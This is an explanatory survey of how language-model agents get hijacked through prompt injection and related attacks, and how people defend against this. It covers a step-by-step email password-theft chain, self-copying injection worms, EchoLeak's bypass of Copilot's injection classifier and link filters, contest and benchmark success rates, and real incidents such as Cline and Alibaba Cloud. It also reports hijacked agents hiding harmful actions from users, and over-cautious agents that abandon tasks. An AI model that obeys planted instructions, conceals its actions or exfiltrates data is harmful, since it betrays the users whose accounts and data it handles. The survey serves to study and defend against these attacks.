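An attacker who cannot change the training data may still be able to repurpose a model through its input. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made image classifiers count squares. They placed a small picture containing one to ten squares in the middle of a larger image and filled the border with a pattern of coloured pixels. They assigned one of the classifier's existing labels to each number, so that "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. Without changing the network's weights, they adjusted the border until the network gave the right label for as many pictures as possible. The same border could then be reused on new pictures. Six networks trained to recognise everyday objects counted the squares with 97.6% to 99.99% accuracy.

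The border works because deep networks are nonlinear. In a linear model, the border would add the same amount to an answer's score whatever the picture showed, so it could favour "ostrich" but couldn't help the model count. In a deep network, the border can change how later layers respond to the picture in the middle. The attack also depends on what the network has already learned. With other borders, the trained networks identified handwritten digits with 95% to 98% accuracy, but five of the six scored below 50% when their weights were random. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) reports that later researchers repurposed image networks to classify DNA sequences and the sentiment of text.

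The attacker needs the model's weights to find the border. This limits the danger, since someone who has the weights can usually run the model at their own expense. The attack makes more sense when a company offers a free service running a model whose weights are public. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make a photo service's classifier solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out automated accounts.

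*SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to hijack a model without changing its training data or its input. In one example, the hijacker uses a model that recognises emotions in faces to identify people. For each photograph, the model produces a score for every emotion and, internally, a longer list of features. The hijacker records these numbers for at least one reference photograph of each person of interest, then compares them with the numbers for a new photograph and picks the closest match. In a test with 40 people who were not in the training data, two of the four network types identified the right person more than 60% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

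The emotion model had learned more about faces than its task required. When the researchers submitted a photograph of someone wearing glasses, most of the closest matches also showed people wearing glasses. They attribute this to spare capacity, and wider versions of the same networks generally identified people better. But spare capacity can't be the whole explanation, because they found that a network with random weights also separated images of different digits fairly well.

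In SnatchML, the hijacker may be the company that operates the model. A company with permission to use cameras for emotion recognition could secretly use the same model to track individuals. The company could show an inspector an unaltered model from a reputable supplier. Checking the weights would not reveal the tracking, because the comparison with the reference photographs happens outside the model.

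### Why injected instructions work

An attacker doesn't need a specially trained border to redirect a language model, because the model already performs whatever task someone describes to it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types an instruction that conflicts with the developer's, for example to get a shop's support assistant to reveal its system prompt. The small print in the wholesaler's invoice was an indirect injection.

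In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) says he coined "prompt injection" for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. He uses "jailbreaking" for attempts to trick a model into producing something its maker has forbidden. Developers who confuse the two may dismiss injection as a problem of embarrassing output, which mainly concerns the model maker, and overlook the risk to their own users' data.

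Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named indirect injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat. They hid instructions in a web page's code, where the chatbot would read them but a visitor would not see them. In one test, the hidden text told the chatbot to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion but gave no advice on how, so the chatbot had to devise its own method. When a researcher posing as a journalist asked about the weather, the chatbot answered and then asked about their plans, their work and whether they wrote under a pen name. It then invented an exclusive online community and offered a link that contained the name in scrambled form.

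The software around a model adds markers to the context to show which text is the system prompt, the user's message, or a tool result such as a web page. Developers train models to give the system prompt the most authority, the user's message less, and tool results none. But the markers are tokens in the same stream as the text they label, so the model has to work out which text has authority, and it can get this wrong.

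Programmers found a reliable defence against SQL injection. As *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains, a parameterised query fixes the structure of a database command before any outside text goes in. The database then treats whatever a visitor types into the form as data. This works because database commands have a strict grammar, but natural language has no grammar that separates an order from a report of an order.

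In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) put identical passages of web text under different markers and trained probes to detect, from a model's activations, which marker a passage was under. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then labelled real user messages to chatbots as tool output. In four open models, the probes gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that this text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. Text that sounded like a user's message had much the same internal effect as text with a user's marker.

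This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues hid a command to upload a private file in web pages that an agent was summarising, and varied the text around it. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text and 70% when it scored highest. Some wordings being more persuasive could explain that difference, but a separate experiment gives good evidence that style itself matters. The researchers injected text written in the style of a model's own reasoning, then rephrased it to keep the argument but remove the style. Success fell from 61% to 10%.

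Models resist many familiar injections. Ye and colleagues think this is mostly because the models have learned to recognise known attacks, and that they would be less reliable against a new one. The probe results come from models with 20 to 120 billion weights, so they may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

There is also a theoretical argument that training alone can't solve the problem completely. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider someone who has to tell trusted from untrusted text using only the model's internal numbers. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

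½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two sets of internal numbers are. It is 0 when they have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap at all. At 0.98, even the best judge would be wrong 1% of the time, and an attacker can look for text that it would get wrong.

The proof is weaker than the title suggests. Trusted and untrusted text certainly overlap when they first enter the model, since both use words like "the" and "send". In later layers, which also take the surrounding text into account, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap without proving it. The probe results make this assumption plausible for current models. Even if it holds, the theorem rules out only a perfect guarantee and doesn't show how often attacks will succeed. It also doesn't apply to designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately or let a program outside the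 model decide which actions to allow.

### From a hidden sentence to a stolen password

Willison gives the example of an email that tells someone's assistant to forward their password-reset messages to an outside address and then delete them. On a typical email assistant, such an attack would run as follows:

1. The attacker sends the email, perhaps with the instruction in white text on a white background.
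2. The victim asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail. The software around the model fetches the messages and puts their full text into the context, including the part that the victim can't see.
3. The model treats the hidden sentence as a request. Besides writing the summary, it outputs a command to search the mailbox for password resets.
4. The software runs the search with the victim's permissions and adds the results to the context.
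5. The model outputs two more commands, one to send the messages to the attacker and one to delete the originals.

The attacker can now request a password reset on one of the victim's accounts and wait for the assistant to forward the link.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of untrusted content, private data and outside communication. In this example, the untrusted email puts the attacker's instruction into the context, the mailbox contains private data worth stealing, and the ability to send mail gives the assistant a way to pass that data to the attacker. An assistant that drafted replies only from a public price list could still follow the instruction, but it would have no private data to reveal. If it could read the mailbox but contact nobody, it couldn't send the password resets to the attacker.

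It is hard to be sure that an assistant can't contact anyone. If it can load an image from the web, it can put stolen text in the image's address, and it can do the same with a link it offers the user. Willison reports that companies have fixed most of the attacks found in their products by blocking channels like these.

Blocking the routes by which data can leave prevents theft, but the attacker may still control the model. The assistant in the example could delete mail or leave an important message out of its summary without contacting anyone outside. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give false summaries of search results, an attack that requires no private data.

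A hijacking can also outlast the conversation it began in. Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant that could save notes, and an injection made it save part of the attack. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the previous conversation. It then read the note and came under the attacker's control again.

### Messages that copy themselves

An injection can spread if it gets the model to copy it somewhere another model will read it. Greshake and colleagues showed this with a mock email assistant, which read a malicious message, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the message to them. If those contacts used similar assistants, each assistant could forward the message again.

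In the Morris II experiment, named after an early internet worm, an injected prompt spread between email assistants without needing them to forward mail on command. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the malicious email contained text to override the assistant's instructions, an order to repeat the whole message, and a harmful task. The assistant automatically stored the email in its document collection. When it later drafted a reply on a related subject, it retrieved the email as background and copied the injected prompt into its draft. The recipient's assistant then stored that reply and the cycle began again, without the recipient having to click on anything.

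The researchers tested this on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five of the generated messages compromised a new assistant. At that rate, an infected assistant that wrote to ten others would infect about two of them, and the outbreak would grow. If it wrote to only three, it would infect 0.6 on average, and the outbreak would die out. The spread therefore depends on both how many messages assistants exchange and how often an injection works.

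*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits an earlier study, *Prompt Infection*, with showing that injections can also pass from model to model without email, through messages that agents exchange directly. The 2026 paper's own experiments found that, contrary to a common assumption in computer security, reading a file can be more dangerous for an agent than writing one. This is because reading brings the attacker's text into the agent's context.

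CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describes an example of a self-copying email that OpenAI published in September 2026. A user asked an assistant to reply to a personal trainer's email and arrange a training session. Hidden text in the email asked for a reply in Spanish that quoted the entire message, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The assistant did both, so its reply carried the same request to whoever read it next. Email replies often quote earlier messages, so the copying would be easy to overlook.

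OpenAI had trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, to look for prompt injections that reproduce themselves, and GPT-Red found this one when attacking a model based on GPT-5.4-mini. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that the company saw no effects outside simulated tools.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent system, on an isolated network. Their injection caused an agent to write the attacker's instructions into a settings file that the agent loads at the start of every session. The agent then carried out those instructions each time it started and passed them to other agents in shared chats. Across 2,250 trials with five language models, the attack succeeded 63% of the time, and in some tests it spread through a chain of up to five agents.

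The chains tended to break when the instructions travelled as ordinary text, because each model paraphrased them slightly and important details eventually disappeared. An infected agent could avoid this by sending a link to the original text or recommending an add-on that contained it, so every new victim got an exact copy. The add-on route was the most successful, at 82%. OpenClaw's built-in sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely, but Zhang and colleagues found almost no public configurations that used effective controls of this kind.

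## How often does hijacking succeed, in tests and in real use?

In recent tests, between 0.5% and 42% of attempts to hijack an AI agent succeeded, depending on the model, who wrote the attacks and what counted as an attempt. Real incidents are harder to count. Researchers have hijacked several widely used products, and outsiders have tried to hijack others, but only one of the cases below is known to have put unwanted software on users' computers.

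### A competition with 464 attackers

The security company Gray Swan AI ran a three-week public contest with US$40,000 in prizes. Its partners included the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31 tries.

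There were 41 scenarios, each with an agent partway through a job for a user. In 18 of them the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or finance, in 15 it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The contestant writes the body of a marketing message that the assistant is about to read, trying to make it mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave that email out of its summary.

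A contestant usually had to make the agent both take the harmful action and hide it from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment. Every score had to be above 7. Nine scenarios used only one of the two checks.

The concealment rule cut the success rate by about half for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about three-quarters for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed the concealment check in about 53% of those, for a final rate of 8.5%. Claude took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts and passed the check in 24% of those, for a final rate of 0.5%.

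Contestants knew far more than a stranger who sends a malicious email. They saw the whole conversation up to the point of injection, the exact action they had to cause, and the tools the agent had used so far. They could also read the agent's response and try again. The organisers hid only the models' names and the full descriptions of the tools. But contestants couldn't send a follow-up message in the same conversation.

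Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. This is right about the attackers' knowledge but less convincing for the success rates, which average skilled contestants with beginners and count every failed draft. A skilled attacker with the same information could succeed more often.

Attackers succeeded least often against the Claude and GPT models and most often against Gemini. General ability predicted resistance poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on a difficult science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. Every model was hijacked in at least one scenario. Contestants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios included in the final results, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.

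Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that used tools, compared with 3.1% for agents that operated a screen and 2.5% for coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, were more similar to the material used in safety training. If so, the lower rate for coding agents would reflect that training and would not show that coding is a safer task for agents.

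### Attacks that work on other models

After the contest, the team replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten a resistant model often worked on other models too. The 44 in this set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates ranging from 44% to 81% across the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the easiest targets, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker therefore gains little against the strongest models by practising on a weak one that is free to download.

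Some attacks needed hardly any changes to work in a new setting. One contestant used 63 nearly identical texts to tell the model that it was inside a simulation with its own control panel. These texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so one person's good idea can have a large effect on the totals.

The most successful general strategy was to insert fake reasoning written as though it were the model's own, which worked in 4.3% of the attempts that used it. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models can give text in the style of their reasoning some of the weight they give the reasoning itself. But the organisers had switched off reasoning mode in most models to treat them alike, so the strategy might work differently on agents that reason before they act. They replayed attacks in both modes only on Kimi K2, where 30% succeeded with reasoning and 35% without.

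### Prepared attacks on 19 models

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on 40 ordinary computing jobs, such as fixing a program or setting up a server. The agents could run any command on an isolated system. The team planted 56 attacks, prepared in advance, in places the agents would come across, including files, file names, settings and the output of other programs. The attacks were meant to steal keys, alter data, gain extra privileges, disable safeguards or bring in unverified software.

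These attacks were run 26,220 times on 19 models without any added defence. A language model that read the record of each run judged 19.6% of the attacks successful on average. A program that looked for concrete traces, such as a stolen file or a changed password, found them in 15.4%. The language model counted a run as successful if the injected text influenced the agent's actions or decisions, even if the agent never finished the attacker's task.

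| Model | Success according to the language model | Success according to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% |

The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks safer than Claude Haiku 4.5 when the judge is a language model, but less safe when the judge is a program. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating Sonnet's 3.2% as evidence of resistance, because a spending limit cut many of its runs short.

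The language-model judge, GPT-4o-mini, also made mistakes. It was itself one of the tested models. The team compared its verdicts with those of people on 219 items, and agreement was only 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A committee of three models reached 0.92. GPT-4o-mini tended to miss successful attacks, so the true average may be higher than 19.6%.

That average also gives every model equal weight. The list includes GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which few companies would now choose for an agent. One Gemini model counts as much as the others, although it contributed only 94 runs. The figures for individual models are more informative, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since.

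A model that completes the user's task may still have been hijacked. GPT-5 finished the task in 94.3% of the runs under attack, more than any other model, but Nguyen and colleagues found that it often also followed injected instructions, treating them as legitimate preparation for the task. A user who checked only whether the task was done would usually have been satisfied.

The software around the model, called the harness, also affects whether attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in a simple research harness, where the agent can only run commands, and repeated them with the same models in two commercial harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. Chance probably accounts for part of the drop, since the competition's winning attacks also failed on many replays against the same model they had originally worked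 on.

### Why the rates don't line up

Two models appeared in both tests. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 1.3% of the time in the competition and 8.4% of the time in INFUSE. GPT-5 took the harmful action in at most about 3% of competition attempts, but the INFUSE attacks influenced it in 26.3% of runs. These differences do not show that either model had become weaker by October or that one of the tests was faulty.

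Much of the difference comes from what each test counts as an attempt. The competition counted every draft that a contestant tried and threw away, whereas INFUSE counted runs of attacks that researchers had already chosen. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 8.5% in the live contest to 45% when the organisers replayed only attacks that had already worked on some model, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 0.5% to 2.5%. Both rates were about five times as high in the replay, although the models, scenarios and rules of success were the same.

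The contest's success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted 67,634 attempts. The overall success rate is 3.2% across all attempts, but it would be 12.8% if only submissions were counted.

The tests also differ in their goals and software, and in how they treat concealment, which INFUSE doesn't require. Each is useful for comparing models under its own rules, but neither measures how likely a particular company's assistant is to be hijacked in a given month, because that also depends on how many people try.

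### What a hundred attempts can do

An attacker with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39, using the formula for repeated tries given earlier). The attacker would need 139 attempts for a better-than-even chance. With an 8.5% chance per attempt, the attacker would have a more than 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

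For every model in the competition, total successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so contestants weren't running out of ways to hijack the models. But the formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success regardless of the others, which isn't true of real attempts.

As in NIST's tests, some targets were almost certainly much harder than others. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, an average of 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, the probability of no success in a given scenario would be 0.995^324, or about 20%, and roughly 7 scenarios would have gone unbeaten, but 24 did. Contestants didn't spread their effort evenly, which explains some of the gap, but differences in difficulty almost certainly contributed too. The 39% figure is therefore too high for an attacker who picks one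 scenario at random and makes all 100 attempts there.

Attempts that reuse the same text also tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a criminal sends one email to 100 companies that use the same assistant. If it works at the first company, it will probably work at many of the others, but if the model has learned to ignore that wording, it may fail everywhere. The average number of victims could be the same as with 100 different emails, but the outcome is much closer to all or nothing.

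Attackers do better when they can learn from earlier attempts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, built a program that plants an instruction, checks whether the agent obeyed, partly obeyed, detected or ignored it, and has a language model rewrite the text accordingly. The program starts from disguises that contestants used in the public competition. The team tested what each part of the method contributed, using a set of tests in which the attack tries to make the agent take a directly harmful action.

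Against Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, a plain instruction never worked. Rewriting the instruction after each failure raised the success rate to 18%, and disguising it well without rewriting it raised the rate to 24%. Combining the two raised it to 67%, after an average of about two and a half rewrites. An attacker who adapts this way is more likely to succeed on the third attempt than on the first, so assuming that every attempt has the same chance of success will underestimate the risk.

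The program also got an agent running in Claude Code to carry out five of nine attacks completely. The agent used MiniMax-M2.1 rather than an Anthropic model, so the result is better evidence about the protection Claude Code provides than about Claude itself. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can watch what the agent does, which the sender of an email usually can't. But many assistants are sold to the public, so an attacker can practise on a private account and send the victim only the version that works, leaving a single attempt in the victim's records.

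Defenders can also respond, for instance by blocking a sender or training the next model on a known attack. Because attackers and defenders both adapt, a measured success rate may be out of date within a few months.

### Demonstrations on products in use

Researchers have found ways to hijack products that companies were already using. The best known is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can search a worker's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the security group Aim Labs could steal this material by sending one email. The victim didn't have to open the message or click on anything.

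The email covered many routine office subjects, so Copilot was likely to retrieve it when the victim later asked a work question. Its hidden purpose was to make Copilot put private data into the address of an image, which the victim's browser would load automatically. Microsoft had protections against this, but the researchers got past each of them. The instructions were written as if for a human reader and never mentioned AI, so the classifier that screens for injections missed the email. The filter that removes outside links did not catch links written in certain formats. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service could be made to pass the request on to the attacker.

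Microsoft says no customer lost data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs told the company about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished its fix in May, before the researchers published in June. The discoverers' statements differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia knew of no setting that would have prevented the attack, but Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a page of questions and answers, says organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external email. That setting would presumably have blocked the entry point, but it would also have stopped Copilot from helping with messages from customers or suppliers.

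Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four attack demonstrations by different research teams in about ten days of July 2026. Adversa AI lists their subjects as Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT's connectors to other services, poisoned memory and forged clicks from browser extensions. The first and last overlap because the Claude for Chrome attack also used forged clicks.

Claude for Chrome is an Anthropic browser extension that can work in a user's online accounts. Manifold Security found that another extension in the same browser could forge a click on Claude's website and start one of nine built-in tasks. TechRadar reports that these tasks include reading Gmail, opening Google Docs, checking a calendar and changing sales records in Salesforce. By default the user had to approve the task, but if the user had switched on the "Act without asking" mode, it ran without asking for approval.

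The Hacker News (2026) confirmed the weakness in the current version of the extension and found no fix as of 14 July. In May, after an earlier flaw, Anthropic had already limited what outside extensions could request, which is why the attacker could choose from only nine tasks. Manifold showed what an attacker could read, but none of these accounts describes a theft from a real user.

This attack relies on the extension failing to check whether a person made the click, not on a model mistaking data for instructions. Browsers mark simulated clicks as untrusted, and programmers can add the missing check with an ordinary software change.

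Another attack demonstrated on the same product has no such simple fix. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Zenity sent an email containing invisible instructions. When the victim asked Claude to summarise recent mail, those instructions could lead to the takeover of the victim's accounts on several websites, because the agent was working in a browser where the victim had already logged in. In January 2026, Zenity reported related findings to OpenAI about its agentic browser. OpenAI acknowledged them, but there was no easy patch, because the attack depends on the agent reading web pages and acting on them across a user's accounts, which is what the product is for.

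### Attempts outside the laboratory

Public records probably miss some real attacks, because a victim might never notice an attack that hides itself. The competition's winners had to make agents hide what they had done, and the EchoLeak email included a way to keep Copilot from citing it. The known cases show what outsiders have tried, but they can't reliably show how common hijacking is.

In July 2025 an attacker got malicious code into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that programmers install as an extension to their code editor. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker used an access token with excessive permissions in Amazon's build system to add the code to the extension's public repository. The release process then automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

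*CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the entry for the flaw from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains that the code was designed to call Amazon's command-line agent on the programmer's computer. That agent could act with the programmer's access. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) reports that the planted commands were meant to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

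The attacker's code contained a syntax error, so it deleted nothing. AWS found that the code had not changed any customer's systems, withdrew the release and replaced the token. Although the case is good evidence of the attacker's intent, it is weak evidence about how often injection works, because no model received the instruction. It also differs from an injection through an email or a web page because the instruction would have come from the user's own trusted software, so a rule that an agent should distrust outside text would not have stopped it.

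By August 2026, criminals were developing their own tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). This suggests that they expect to profit from it, but the report doesn't establish an entry point, a level of access or a loss in any particular case.

The most recent hijacking attempt came from Alibaba Cloud. In early December 2026, a developer reported that the company's official command-line tool, which programmers and their agents use to manage rented computers, was returning errors that contained instructions for AI agents. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes English text instructing the agent to send back the user's login name, email address and internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own task, instructions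 and tools. An agent running such a tool on a programmer's computer can often look up all of these.

Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the prompts. It said they were a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by an agent's high rate of requests. But the developer received the text again after a single request, provided it carried the official tool's identifying string. The connection had a valid certificate for the company's service, which makes tampering by a third party unlikely. Another user of the same forum could not reproduce the behaviour.

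The developer supplied none of the information. There is no evidence that any other agent did, but the company hasn't said whether it received any. It has promised to stop returning such messages as prompts. Whatever its reasons, the company tried to give other people's agents a task their users had not chosen, which is hijacking in the sense used here. An agent would have had more reason than usual to comply, because the request came from a service its user had deliberately connected to.

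### The Cline compromise

The clearest case of harm involves Cline, an open-source coding agent. In December 2025 its developers set up an AI agent to sort the problem reports on Cline's GitHub page. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and could execute commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, and the report's title went straight into the agent's context.

According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the sorting agent had limited permissions and couldn't change Cline's code, but it shared a store of temporary files with the process that published new versions each night. Someone who could run commands through the agent could replace some of those files, wait for the nightly process to load them, and steal the tokens used to publish software in Cline's name.

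The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and described it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). In a private copy of the project, Khan gave a report a title that presented installing an extra program as a routine step before sorting the report. The agent installed the program in every test, although it used the same model that had resisted 99.5% of attempts in the competition. The two results are compatible because Khan didn't need to conceal the attack and could choose a request that looked like normal work for that agent. A low average success rate is therefore little protection for a system that can easily be attacked in one particular way.

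Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times, but got no useful response. After Khan made it public on 9 February, Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began to replace its tokens, but it deleted the wrong one and left an exposed token active. Khan passed on an anonymous message from someone who claimed to have working credentials, and Cline replied that it had replaced them all.

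On 17 February somebody used the remaining token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. It was identical to the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw, the agent system later attacked in the AgentWorm study. Likhith (2026), at the security company StepSecurity, reports about 4,000 downloads in the roughly eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

Cline found no sign that the intruder had taken user data or altered its source code, and it considers OpenClaw harmless. The known harm is therefore a stolen token and unwanted software on users' machines. It could have been much worse, because the intruder could have used the same token to publish a program that stole passwords.

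Prompt injection probably gave the thief the first way in, but this is unconfirmed. Khan found failures in the nightly publishing process between 31 January and 3 February that looked like the work of a known tool for tampering with stored files. The sorting agent was the most obvious route to those files, but Khan couldn't establish that the thief had used it.

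## What protects a deployed model from being hijacked?

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions from the wrong source, screen its inputs and actions for signs of an attack, or restrict what a hijacked agent can do. Training and screening make attacks fail more often. Restrictions can rule out some attacks, but they also stop an agent from finishing some of its ordinary tasks.

### Training a model to rank instructions by source

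In instruction-hierarchy training, a developer gives the model conflicting instructions from different sources and rewards it for following the source with more authority, such as the system prompt over a web page. OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B this way.

The research methods StruQ and SecAlign train models on documents that contain injections. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how they differ. In StruQ, the trainer records the model's action on a clean document, adds an injection, and trains the model to take the same action. The loss is again −ln *p*, where *p* is now the probability that the model gives to that action after reading the altered document. In SecAlign, the trainer supplies two responses to the altered document, one that serves the user and one that obeys the injection, and makes the first more likely relative to the second.

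Models with such training resist most prepared attacks but do worse against an attacker who keeps adapting. A program run by He and colleagues rewrote its injection up to 248 times for each of 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a test set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat work. The program hijacked Llama-3.1-8B in seven tasks and a copy trained with a later version of SecAlign in five. It hijacked GPT-OSS-20B in 37, so that model's built-in hierarchy was not enough to protect it. The team had no copy of the model without the hierarchy, so they couldn't measure how much the training helped. Adaptive attacks have broken many published defences that did well in their original tests.

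### More training attacks, less protection

This kind of training needs thousands of injections, so developers have another language model write them and reward it for each one that works. A November 2026 paper by He and colleagues compared two such attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each attacked Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model at least once in 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

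The team then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection by reinforcement learning. They tested both copies on the 40 AgentDojo tasks with three kinds of attack that neither had seen in training, and reported the success rate of the most effective attack on each. This was 47.5% for the copy trained on the larger collection and 27.5% for the other. The table adds results for Llama-3.1-8B and for supervised training, in which the model imitates recorded good behaviour, as in StruQ.

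| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% |

This is weak evidence for a general rule. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the largest gap is between 19 tasks and 11, and that the team had picked tasks where simple attacks already worked on an unprotected model. The other gaps are only one or two tasks. For Llama, the two collections were nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so those rows barely test the effect of size. Every row compares one trained agent with another, so none shows that training is worse than no training.

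The proposed explanation, that many of the attacks were near-duplicates, has better support. Once a generator finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by rewording that trick. Both generators have a mechanism that encourages variety, but it measures variety in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its own by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

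To check for repetition, He and colleagues had a language model describe the trick behind each attack, then reduced the descriptions to a list of basic tricks. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from an unrelated source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped rising early in the run. The team's own generator received an extra reward for successful attacks that its list could not explain, and its score reached about 0.6. It produced the largest collection, 8,299 attacks, but the copy of Qwen3-4B trained on them with reinforcement learning had the lowest worst-case rate, 20%. A large collection therefore does no harm as long as its attacks differ.

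*AutoPI* (2026) cites a similar experiment, in which adding attacks that mostly followed two templates to the training data raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. It also cites a case at Anthropic, where training early versions of a model to recognise injections in tool results made them more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user pasted in.

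Training can also make an agent too cautious. An agent that gives up whenever a document contains something like an order is hard to hijack, but it doesn't finish the user's task. Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before training, and 49.5% to 60.8% after training on attacks from PISmith or RL-Hammer.

He and colleagues avoided this loss by grading each token of the agent's output separately. The trainer rewards a token if it would be more likely had the agent been told to ignore the injection than had it been told to obey. The resulting agent completed 65% of ordinary tasks. When the team trained three other models the same way, the program with 248 tries hijacked them in 2.5%, 5% and 10% of the 40 tasks.

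### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is usually a separate classifier that looks for injections in documents before the agent reads them, or for suspicious actions before the agent carries them out. How useful it is depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose an email assistant reads a million messages, 100 of which contain injections. Its detector catches 99% of the injections and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages. It would then flag 99 injections and 9,999 harmless messages, so about 99% of its alerts would be false.

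100 × 0.99 = 99 injections flagged

999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 harmless messages flagged

99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. An employee who has to check them all will soon start to dismiss them, and a system that deletes flagged mail automatically will lose almost 10,000 genuine messages. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. The developer can lower that rate by making the detector less sensitive, but then more injections get through.

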